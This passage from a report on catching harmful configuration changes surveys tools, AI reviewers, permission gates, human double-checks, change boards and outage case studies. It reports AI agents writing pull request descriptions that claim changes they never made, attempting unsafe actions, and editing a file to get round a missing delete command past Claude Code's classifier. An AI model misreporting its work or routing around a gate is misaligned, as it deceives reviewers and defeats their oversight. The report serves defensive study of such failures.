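Xu and colleagues built a tool called Rela to replace most of the reading. The engineer writes down which traffic should move and where, and all other traffic must stay the same. Rela compares the two versions of the network and reports any traffic that breaks either requirement. The change that took four attempts moved more than 100,000 flows of traffic, but about ten lines were enough to specify it.

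The researchers tried Rela on all the complex, high-risk changes to the provider's global network over seven months. The network has more than 1,000 routers. For 93% of the changes, the engineer's statement would need fewer than ten terms, and Rela could check 80% of the changes within 20 minutes. The provider was integrating Rela into its normal procedure for changes. These figures show that the method is practical on a very large network, but not how many harmful changes engineers caught with it or how often an engineer's statement was wrong.

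A default of "everything else stays the same" is a promising way to catch omissions. Xu and colleagues introduce Rela with the example of moving all traffic off a link before shutting it for maintenance, which is similar to the step that Optus and Nokia left out. An engineer who forgets to divert emergency calls will probably also forget to write a rule about them. With Rela's default, the engineer wouldn't need to write that rule, as long as the model included both the calls and the shutdown. Rela handles routers that forward each message independently, so engineers couldn't use it on a telephone network without adapting it.

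### Running an agent's commands on staged files

An agent's approval prompt usually shows a command, and the reviewer has to guess its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* looked at how often this causes trouble in its 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 158 of which described confirmed harm. The rest were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

The researchers judged that the user's review, or the lack of it, was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports (36%). In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but it runs whatever the file contains. Most of the others involved users who had approved everything in advance. These counts don't show how much uninformative prompts or advance approval raise the risk.

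As a remedy, the researchers built YoloFS, a file system that lets users see the effects of an agent's changes before deciding whether to keep them. When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the real file alone. The agent sees its own version and keeps working. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, altered, renamed or deleted, and either makes the changes permanent or discards them. The agent can't make them permanent itself. Discarding changes can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS can ask the user before an agent opens a sensitive file.

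This staging protects only files on the user's machine. If an agent tells a cloud provider to delete a database, discarding the staged files won't bring it back. For the backup alarm, the staged result would be one file with a 0 changed to a 10.

To test YoloFS, the researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. For example, a program for tidying code deleted documents. After each command, Claude Code saw a list of the affected files. It noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks.

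The other three are more relevant to configuration. In two, a command had overwritten settings files, and the agent looked at the result and accepted it. It judged one set of new values "safe and expected". In the third, it accepted the deletion of a source code folder as a normal part of releasing software. The paper classes all three as correctable by the user, because the changes were still waiting for approval.

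However, no users took part and a script answered the prompts, so the experiment shows that YoloFS preserves the chance to catch an error, but not that people would catch it. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS also cut average interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, which might leave people with more attention for the final list. The three tasks the agent got wrong would make a good first test of whether people catch errors there, since researchers already know the damage and would only need to ask people whether to keep the changes.

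## Do AI-written summaries and AI reviewers help the human reviewer?

The computed effects of a change can run to thousands of lines, so many teams also have an AI explain or check the change. The agent that made the change usually writes a description of it. A second model may read the change and leave comments. An automated gate may also block some of the agent's actions without human approval. Unlike a logical solver, a language model can be wrong about what a change does, so the value of these aids depends on their error rates and on how much the human reviewer relies on them.

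### Descriptions by the agent that made the change

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) checked 23,247 pull requests written by AI agents for descriptions that don't match the change. They scored each one on three rough signs: whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the agent changed the types of file the description mentions, and whether the wording fits the type of task. By this measure, 406 pull requests (1.7%) were badly mismatched. The true rate may well be higher, because the method found only 55% of the clear mismatches in a sample the researchers read by hand.

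They also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by type. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was a description that claimed changes the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes. Either problem could weaken a safeguard. A reviewer who trusts the description won't look for an edit it omits, and if the description claims a new alarm that doesn't exist, no line in the diff will show that the alarm is missing.

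Maintainers merged 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others, but this gap may overstate how often they notice a mismatch. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers merged only 8 of those. Many were probably unfinished drafts, since the researchers advise reviewers to check for an empty diff and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Without Copilot, the paper's figures imply that maintainers merged most of the mismatched pull requests, about 62%, compared with about 82% of the others. Mismatches remained linked to lower acceptance after adjustment for size, task and agent.

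Agents' descriptions of their code changes don't seem to be worse than people's in general. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) used two automatic measures to compare the meaning of each description with that of its diff, and agents scored slightly higher than people on both (0.94 against 0.93, and 0.83 against 0.78).

Neither study tested whether a description states a change's effect correctly. A description that falsely claims the backup alarm's new threshold still catches real failures would probably score well on either test, because it is about the right setting.

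### Comments from a second model

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how starting from an AI's review affects a human reviewer. They had 29 professional developers (one had returned to university) review small programs with planted issues, most of which concerned structure or documentation rather than faults. They compared three starting points, with 24 reviews for each: no prior review, a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), and a list of every planted issue, which the researchers presented as AI-written.

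| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | List of every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on, in total | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers reported more issues when they had ChatGPT's review, but they found no more of the planted ones. The extra issues were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues people found themselves averaged 1.8, and those from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. Reviewers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points and tended to stay near the lines it had picked out. They saved no time, since they had to check each comment against the code, and they were no more confident.

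ChatGPT missed serious faults, including a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16. The 8 is a valid number in the wrong place, much like the alarm's threshold.

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had 85 developers review a change with or without an existing comment about a bug. The researchers expected the comment to draw attention away from other kinds of bug, but found no sign of this. When the comment was about a kind of bug that reviewers rarely check for, developers were more likely to find a second bug of that kind. The comment made no detectable difference for common kinds of bug.

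The two results are compatible, since a full page of comments can make a review look finished, while a single comment clearly leaves more to check. If that explains the difference, one short AI question about how often the backup runs could be more useful than a dozen remarks about naming. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 53% of developers reported AI comments that were too wordy or complex, and 39% reported too many of them.

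Extra AI text also takes time to check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta in late 2024, in which an AI drafted fixes for reviewers' comments. Total review time rose by 3.0%, which could be chance, but reviews took longer when more suggestions were shown. Reviewers felt responsible for checking the fixes, so Meta collapsed the fixes by default in the next trial.

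#### Current models on faults that pass the tests

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models find many more faults, but they still miss many of the kind that matters here. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the project's usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could open any file in the project and run their own tests.

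| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

"Effort" is a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. False alarms were fairly rare, at 27 in 315 reviews of correct changes. The standard for counting a change as wrong may have been too strict. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked, so the real miss rates could be lower. Still, like latent errors, all of the wrong changes had already passed ordinary tests.

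No people took part, so the experiment can't show whether a human reviewer would have caught the rest or checked less carefully after the AI's approval. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* still called for controlled studies of automation bias in reviewing AI-written changes and of AI reviewing AI output.

Developers' explanations for wrong AI comments fit the backup example well. In *Level Up!*, 32% said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, and 28% said it lacked code or documents from outside the pull request. Almost half had responded by giving the AI reviewer access to more material.

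### Telling a model that the code is safe

An AI reviewer often reads the author's description along with the diff, and a reassuring description can change its answer. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, showed six models 247 files with known security flaws and 250 repaired files. They asked about each file in neutral terms and again after asserting that it was free of that type of flaw. The table shows how often each model flagged a file as vulnerable.

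| Model | Flawed files, neutral | Flawed files, "safe" | Repaired files, neutral | Repaired files, "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

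Detection fell by 16 to 93 percentage points for the first four models the team tested. It fell by 22 points for Sonnet 4.5, which they added later, and by 7 points for Opus 4.5, a drop that could be due to chance. Stronger models may therefore be less affected.

However, in neutral conditions the models flagged nearly every file, including the repaired ones, so their high detection rates meant little. The reassurance mostly made them less likely to flag any file, flawed or repaired. Sonnet 4.5 even became better at distinguishing the two, as the gap between its flag rates for flawed and repaired files was 21 points instead of 2. Reassurance might suit a team that wants fewer false alarms, but the team would also miss more flaws.

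The wording in the experiment was blunter than most pull request descriptions. But agents routinely describe their changes as safe or tested, and an AI reviewer that reads such a claim first no longer gives a fully independent opinion. An easy precaution is to have the model examine the diff and related files before it sees the description.

### A gate that ignores the agent's explanations

Anthropic built this precaution into Claude Code's auto mode, the automated gate that stopped far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, explains that auto mode allows actions that only read information and edits to files inside the project. It sends most other actions, such as shell commands and requests to outside services, to a classifier, which is a language model.

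The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same information and makes the final decision. The agent learns why an action was blocked and can try a safer approach, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's past and proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they could lead it to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. File contents and command results are also left out, since an attacker could plant instructions there. The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overreaching actions when all this material was included.

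| | Ordinary actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but produces more misses. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases were also limited to actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

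In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic warned, and repeated in August, that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

Anthropic has since reported lower miss rates on other tests. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Because these were deliberate attacks, the 7% is weak evidence of how often the classifier misses honest mistakes by an agent that misunderstood its task.

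#### Outside tests

Researchers outside Anthropic have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, many deliberately vague, such as cleaning up old jobs on a shared system where only some of the jobs belonged to the user. Claude Code attempted 142 unsafe actions, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%). The classifier checked 91 of the 142 and allowed 64 (70.3%). The other 51 were file edits, which it did not check.

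Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. The file edits are more worrying for configuration. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored items, it edited the file that listed them, and the gate didn't check the edit.

The backup alarm edit would also skip the classifier. Anthropic exempts edits inside a project partly because people can review them later through version control, so the pull request reviewer would have to check this change. A later command to apply the edited files might go through the classifier, which could then detect that the agent had changed a 0 to a 10. But the classifier would not have the schedule, even if the agent had read it.

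Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe Caper, a tool that gives an AI approver more information by running each command in an isolated copy of the project and telling it what the command did. Caper then keeps or undoes the result. They tested it on 682 tasks with a hidden danger and on 102 in which a harmless-looking tool deleted or overwrote files.

| | Tasks with a hidden danger that ended in harm | Tasks with a destructive tool that ended in harm |
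|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% |
| Caper in place of auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% |

Caper did even better outside Claude Code, with harm in 6.7% of the first set of tasks. The researchers used an OpenAI model as auto mode's classifier, so the table compares designs and doesn't measure Anthropic's product. The results do suggest that seeing effects helps an AI approver a lot. Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the second set of tasks without the report of effects, and only 1.0% with it.

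But Caper checks shell commands and leaves direct file edits to other safeguards. Running the alarm edit in an isolated copy would also reveal no problem unless a backup failed there.

### When does a second check add protection?

It is tempting to multiply. If an AI misses half of the harmful changes and a person misses half, then a quarter should get past both. The exact rule is slightly different:

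share that gets through = share the AI misses × share of *those* that the person also misses

The person's miss rate on changes the AI missed equals their usual miss rate only if the misses are independent, meaning that a change the AI missed is no harder for the person than any other. Suppose there are 100 harmful changes, and the AI and the person would each catch 50 alone. If their misses are independent, the person would catch 25 of the 50 changes the AI missed.

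| | Independent misses | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by the AI | 50 | 50 |
| Of those, caught by the person | 25 | 0 |
| Get through | 25 | 50 |

In the second case, 50 of the errors are visible in the diff and 50 depend on a file that neither reviewer opens. Both reviewers catch the visible errors and miss the rest, so the person catches nothing that the AI missed. Each reviewer catches 50% of the errors in both cases, so a team that measures each reviewer's detection rate separately can't tell which case it is in.

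Reviewers may also miss the same errors as the AI because they check less carefully once it has approved a change. For example, a reviewer might normally catch half of all errors, but only a tenth of those the AI has passed. If there are 100 errors and the AI catches 50, this reviewer would let 45 through. If the AI catches only 30, the reviewer would let 63 through, more than the 50 they would miss without AI.

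In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and people working alone found a median of 50%. Two independent checks with those rates would together find about 71%, but people who had ChatGPT's review found a median of 50%. The comparison is rough because it mixes an average with a median, but the shortfall is large. The narrower range of lines these people commented on suggests that they searched less for themselves.

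A human and an AI reviewer can miss the same commands more often than chance would predict, even when neither knows the other's answer. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. Both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, compared with about 100 if their misses had been independent. The difference is small because the testers caught so few commands. The same tendency would have a larger effect with better human reviewers.

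Adding more AI reviewers has the same problem. In a small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found textbook bugs every time. But when a function for estimating interest rates used the wrong method, all five of its reviews raised a different issue and declared the code correct. Five approvals gave no more assurance than one, because each review lacked the same piece of knowledge about the field. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) found that two AI passes caught 22 of 24 planted defects, while one pass caught 14. However, the 24 came from three runs on the same eight cases, and once Kwon allowed for that, the difference could have been chance.

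Reviewers are more likely to miss different things if they start from different information. Tufano and colleagues suggest that people write their own comments before seeing the AI's. A team could also assign the AI reviewer a job the person probably won't do, such as opening every file that a changed alarm depends on and stating how often the alarm could fire.

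## Do second approvers, change boards and staged rollouts catch what one reviewer misses?

Many organisations don't leave a risky change to one reviewer, with or without AI help. After the Kiro disruption, for example, Amazon began requiring peer review for access to live systems. Other companies send changes to a board, or apply them to a small part of the system first. These extra checks can help only if they reveal something the earlier ones didn't.

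### Two people and one automated aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether two people resist an automated aid's mistakes better than one. They used the flight simulator from their earlier experiment, with 48 students working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" flew and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the map and gauges while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

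The pairs did no better than the people working alone. According to Skitka's report to NASA, which appears to describe the same experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce and followed an average of 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no detectable difference to either number.

The students missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If the pilot and co-pilot had missed events independently, both would have missed the same one only about 10% of the time, or roughly 0.6 events out of six. The experiment was large enough to detect a drop of that size, but it might not have detected a small one.

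One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Skitka cites research in which people made more than twice as many errors on a watching task in groups of three as alone. The multiplication problems may also have distracted the co-pilots, but a second approver usually has other work to do too.

### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have used second checks for decades. Many require two nurses to check a medicine before a child receives it. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) argues for ending this requirement, largely because of an earlier study by Westbrook's own team. In that study, observers in a Sydney children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check then compared each dose with the child's medical record.

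Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of the doses, in which a second nurse works through the prescription, the calculation and the prepared medicine without hearing the first nurse's answers. Only 36 of these doses (1%) received one. Another 3,296 (93%) received a "primed" check, in which one nurse told the other some of the details to be confirmed, such as the name of the drug.

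| | Errors per 100 doses with a second check | Errors per 100 doses without a complete second check |
|---|---|---|
| Second check required | 72 | 71 |
| Second check optional | 29 | 37 |

The counts are high because they include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors. Where policy required a second check, doing one made no detectable difference to the odds of an error. But only 231 of those doses were given without the check, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower odds to 21% higher.

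Nurses made fewer errors when they chose to have a second check. Perhaps a check works better when somebody has a doubt. But the doses the nurses chose to check may have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

Other hospital research suggests why a primed check achieves so little. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses' double-checks could have stopped 29 errors but stopped none of them. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes primed checks on children's wards as "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That reasoning is especially dangerous with latent errors, because a setting can be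 wrong for days without causing any trouble.

#### When the second check really is independent

Westbrook's team then ran a randomized trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026). In a simulation, 82 nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes with an independent second check.

| | Errors caught by one nurse | Errors caught with an independent second check |
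|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Nurses with at least five years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Nurses with less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The second check helped overall, but it caught only about a third of the errors that a single nurse would have missed. If the two nurses' misses had been unrelated, it would have caught about two thirds. The benefit came from the experienced nurses, and the small drop among newer ones could be due to chance. Independent checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

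Westbrook writes in the 2026 article that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. That figure seems to be for the nurse who checked first, who caught fewer errors when a colleague was also going to check. The two nurses together still caught more errors than one nurse alone. The trial is therefore better evidence for independent checks than Westbrook suggests, although the nurses said that such checks weren't feasible on a busy ward.

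#### The second approver of a pull request

A second approver is usually in the same position as the primed nurse. When they open the backup alarm edit, they can already see the agent's description, the passed tests and a colleague's approval. If the colleague has also sent a message saying "just raises a noisy threshold, can you approve?", the second approver knows the expected answer before reading the change.

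To make the check independent, a team could hide the first verdict until the second person has recorded theirs, but this alone wouldn't help if neither person opened the backup schedule. Before showing the second person the edit, the team could also ask them when the alarm should go off. Someone who answered "whenever the nightly backup fails" could then compare the 10 with that answer. Researchers don't seem to have tested either idea on configuration changes.

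AI agents also make it less clear who the second person is. Regulations often require separation of duties, which means nobody can both write and approve a change. If the agent counts as the author, the engineer who asked for the change can approve it, so only one person is involved. A team that wants two people's judgement should treat whoever asked for the change as its author.

### What the evidence says about change boards

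A change advisory board is a group from outside the team that approves or rejects significant changes, often at a regular meeting. *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a survey by DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, is an important source of evidence against such boards. Almost 1,000 people answered questions about their own organisations. DORA recruited them through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, and acknowledges they probably came from organisations already familiar with the methods it studies.

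DORA grouped respondents by how often their organisation released changes, how long a change took to reach users, how long the service took to recover from an incident, and what share of changes failed. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group if a board or senior manager outside the team had to approve significant changes. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It recommends review by a colleague on the same team, supported by automated tests and monitoring.

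The figure of 2.6 is weak evidence about safety, because two of the four measures are about speed, and waiting for a board slows changes down almost by definition. The finding on failed changes is more relevant, but the survey measured failures coarsely. The lowest possible answer was "0–15%", which was the median in three of the four groups, so a board that cut failures from 10% to 5% would not have changed the answer.

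The survey also covered a single point in time, so it can't establish whether boards cause poor performance. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after failed releases, which alone could make boards more common in troubled organisations. DORA argues that extra approvals lead teams to release changes less often and in larger batches, which are riskier. Its data fit this explanation, which is also plausible because large changes are much harder to review.

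For protective settings, the definition of failure is a bigger problem. DORA counted a change as failed if it degraded the service and somebody had to repair it. The backup alarm edit doesn't visibly degrade anything, so it would count as a success whether or not a board had approved it.

#### Boards that almost never refuse

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, analysed records of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Change boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year. Major changes led to incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes.

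The FCA says this calls into question how well boards work as a safeguard, and that many may act more like flight controllers, keeping changes from conflicting with each other. The figures don't rule out that boards help, though. Major changes are more complex and might have failed even more often without a board. Engineers may also prepare more carefully, or withdraw a weak proposal, if they know they must defend it. The FCA found fewer problems at firms that released smaller changes more often, which supports DORA's findings. It also found fewer problems at firms with longer-established governance, which is a reason not to dismiss formal oversight altogether.

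#### Harm that nobody can reverse

The argument for light approval depends on finding and fixing mistakes quickly. If a bad change breaks a website for four minutes, a company may reasonably prefer many fast releases and an occasional repair. The argument fails when the error is silent or the harm is permanent. If a company loses its database because an alarm threshold was set wrong, it can correct the threshold in seconds, but it won't get the data back.

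A board could help in such cases by bringing in people with different knowledge. The person who runs the backups might quickly see that a threshold of 10 makes no sense. A board of senior managers working through 40 changes in an hour probably wouldn't notice. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, and advises teams to identify high-risk changes early and give them extra scrutiny. For a protective setting, this could mean asking for approval from whoever is responsible for the function it protects, without sending every other change to the board.

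### How Rogers' risk rating fell from high to low

Any rule that gives risky changes more scrutiny needs a way to decide which changes are risky. An outage at the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers on 8 July 2022 shows how this can go wrong. More than 12 million customers lost phone or internet service, and restoring it took until the next morning. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for Canada's telecommunications regulator, explains what happened.

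Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases. It had rated the first change high risk and later ones medium. Its rating method gave credit for earlier successes, so by the sixth phase the rating had fallen to low. At that level, changes didn't need a laboratory test, senior approval or additional scrutiny.

In the sixth phase, staff tidying up the configuration files deleted a filter from the routers that connect customers to the core. The filter had limited how much routing information (the data routers use to decide where to send traffic) could pass into the core. Without it, so much of this information reached the core routers that they began to fail within two minutes.

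The earlier successes might have shown that the team worked carefully, but they were poor evidence that this step was safe. Each phase was a different change, and the risk of deleting the filter depended on what the filter did. A reviewer who relaxes after a run of good changes makes a similar mistake. Rogers had built that mistake into a formula, so it applied no matter how alert anyone was. Xona Partners concluded that a change of this kind should have been rated high risk and tested in a laboratory, in line with industry practice.

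A laboratory test might well have exposed the problem if the test network had carried enough routing information to overload a router. Xona Partners stresses that test equipment must reflect the live network. Rogers did audit configuration changes, but the audit failed to flag the deletion.

The outage also exposed a latent error. Rogers hadn't limited how much routing information its core routers would accept, a safeguard that keeps a flood of it from crashing them. The omission did no visible harm until Rogers deleted the filter, and a reviewer looking at the diff for the sixth phase would have seen the deletion but not the missing limit.

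Recovery was slow for reasons that also matter to reviewers. Rogers had made several changes that night, so engineers didn't know which one to reverse and at first focused on the wrong routers. They needed the failed network to access the equipment, and many of their phones relied on it too. Finding the cause took them about 14 hours. Rogers' radio masts were still working, so many customers' phones didn't switch to a rival network and couldn't reach emergency services. Optus customers had a similar problem three years later.

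### What two sets of rules require

Some rules already require organisations to consider the effects of a change before making it. One example is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, which federal agencies have to follow and many companies use voluntarily. Its control CM-3 requires an organisation to decide which types of change need formal control, approve or reject each proposed change of those types with explicit regard to its effects on security and privacy, and record the decision. CM-4 requires the organisation to analyse those effects beforehand.

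A reviewer could satisfy both controls on paper by writing "no security impact" next to the backup alarm edit. An addition to CM-4, intended for systems where a failure would do moderate or serious harm, also requires the organisation to verify after a change that the affected safeguards still work and produce the desired result. If the company counts the alarm as one of those safeguards, someone has to check that it can still page people.

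Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. It explicitly mentions automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it, though Skitka's experiments suggest that awareness may reduce some errors but not others. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the article also requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

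The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An ordinary coding agent that edits a company's alarms would usually fall outside it, but an AI system used as a safety component in running an electricity supply could fall within it. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should therefore confirm which date is in force before relying on the article.

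The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to the DORA survey) requires European financial firms to separate duties and keep thorough records when they change their systems, according to *ICT Change Management under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (Aquilina, 2026).

### Staged rollout and automatic reversal

All of these checks rely on people to predict what a change will do. A staged rollout reveals some of the effects before the change reaches every machine. The company applies the change to perhaps 1% of its machines and watches signals such as error rates and response times. If they stay normal, it extends the change to 10%, and then to the rest. If they get worse, a program restores the old settings.

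A staged rollout applies the same change at every stage, unlike Rogers' seven phases. Success on the first machines is therefore evidence about the others, at least for faults that can show up in the signals.

Two outages at Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects many websites, show what can happen without these stages. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions caused duplicate entries in a file that Cloudflare's software uses to recognise bots. The file doubled in size and, according to Cloudflare's account (quoted in Willison, 2025), then went to every machine in its network. The larger file exceeded the software's limit on the file's size, so the software failed.

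Cloudflare had been introducing the database change gradually, but it sent each new version of the file generated from that database everywhere at once. A reviewer who approves a gradual change may therefore need to check whether anything downstream will spread its effects immediately.

On 5 December, Cloudflare was rolling out a firewall change in stages to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so engineers switched the tool off. They made this small change, which must have seemed harmless, through a different system that sends settings to the whole network within seconds. It triggered an old bug and caused an outage of about 25 minutes, affecting customers who accounted for more than a quarter of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

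Cloudflare has since built Snapstone, a tool that gives configuration changes a gradual rollout, live monitoring and automatic reversal by default. Its teams could already do this, but it took each of them considerable effort and they did it inconsistently.

#### Faults that no signal reveals

During the November outage, Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software. The newer one crashed and returned errors, which any monitor would detect. The older one kept working but gave every request a bot score of 0, according to Stas in Ops' *Cloudflare Incident* (2025). Customers who used the score to block bots could have turned real visitors away. A rollout program that checked only for crashes and errors would have reversed the change on the newer version but let it continue on the older one.

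The backup alarm edit is even harder to catch. Suppose the company has grown to 100 databases, each with a nightly backup and its own alarm. It raises the threshold to 10 on one alarm, then on ten alarms, then on all 100. At every stage the backups run, the website responds and nothing returns an error.

A longer wait between stages wouldn't help much. Even if a backup failed during the rollout, the changed alarm would stay silent, so a program that watches for pages would not reverse the change. Automatic reversal could even make the system less safe, because a change that repaired a dead alarm might set off a burst of overdue pages, and the program might respond by restoring the broken version.

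### Testing the alarm on purpose

To expose the error, someone has to create the emergency the alarm is meant for. Comparing two possible tests shows that the details of the test matter.

| Test | Old threshold (above 0) | New threshold (above 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Send the alarm a made-up count of 11 failures | Pages the engineer | Pages the engineer |
| Make one nightly backup fail | Pages the engineer | Stays silent |

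The first test checks only that the alarm follows its rule, and the rule is wrong. An agent that had just set the threshold to 10 might well write this test, since 11 is the obvious number to try. The second test starts from the event the company cares about, so the tester doesn't need to know that 10 is too high or even look at the threshold. It also covers everything between the backup and the engineer's phone, including whether the system counts failures correctly and has the right phone number.

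A company could run the second test on a copy of the system before merging the change, and again at the first stage of the rollout. It would also need to repeat the test regularly, because a later change to the backup schedule could disable the alarm even if the threshold stayed the same. The test wakes someone up or interrupts their work, and a careless test could leave a real database without that night's backup. Using a spare database avoids the missed backup.

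Many organisations don't test their safeguards this way. In DORA's 2019 survey, only 40% of respondents said their organisation tested disaster recovery on live systems at least once a year, for example by switching to standby equipment. DORA compares an untested recovery plan to backups that nobody has practised restoring. Xona Partners took the lack of a backup connection to Rogers' operations centre as a sign that staff had not thoroughly practised the recovery plan.

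### Locks and outright blocks

For some changes, a company may not want to depend on anyone's judgement at the time of review. A deletion lock prevents a resource, such as a database, from being deleted until someone removes the lock. The forum user whose encryption edit would have replaced a database had such a lock.

How well a deletion lock protects a database depends on where the lock is kept. Terraform's lock is a line in the block of text that defines the database, so an agent that deletes the whole block also deletes the lock, and Terraform no longer has any instruction to protect the database. Cloud providers such as Amazon offer a lock on the database itself, which stays in place whatever happens to the file. An agent with enough access can still switch that lock off and then delete the database, unless the company gives it credentials that don't allow it to remove locks. Even then,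 the lock only prevents deletion of the whole database, and a command could still empty its tables.

A company can also block whole classes of changes before they reach the live system. DORA gives the example of an automatic check that stops any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a set amount, even if a colleague has approved it. A similar check could reject any alarm threshold equal to or higher than the number of backups scheduled in the period. With one backup a night, this would block the change from 0 to 10. Somebody would have to think of the rule in advance, but only once, and it would work equally well however tired the reviewers were.

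Such blocks suit changes that people can define precisely and that are hardly ever right. A broader rule, such as one forbidding any edit to an alarm, would also stop engineers from fixing a broken alarm. They would then need a way to request exceptions, and if they used it often, the person granting exceptions would face the same stream of routine approvals as before. The rules are also protective settings. If they are stored with the rest of the configuration, an agent could relax a rule and make the forbidden change in a single pull request, so the company should keep them where the agent can't edit them.
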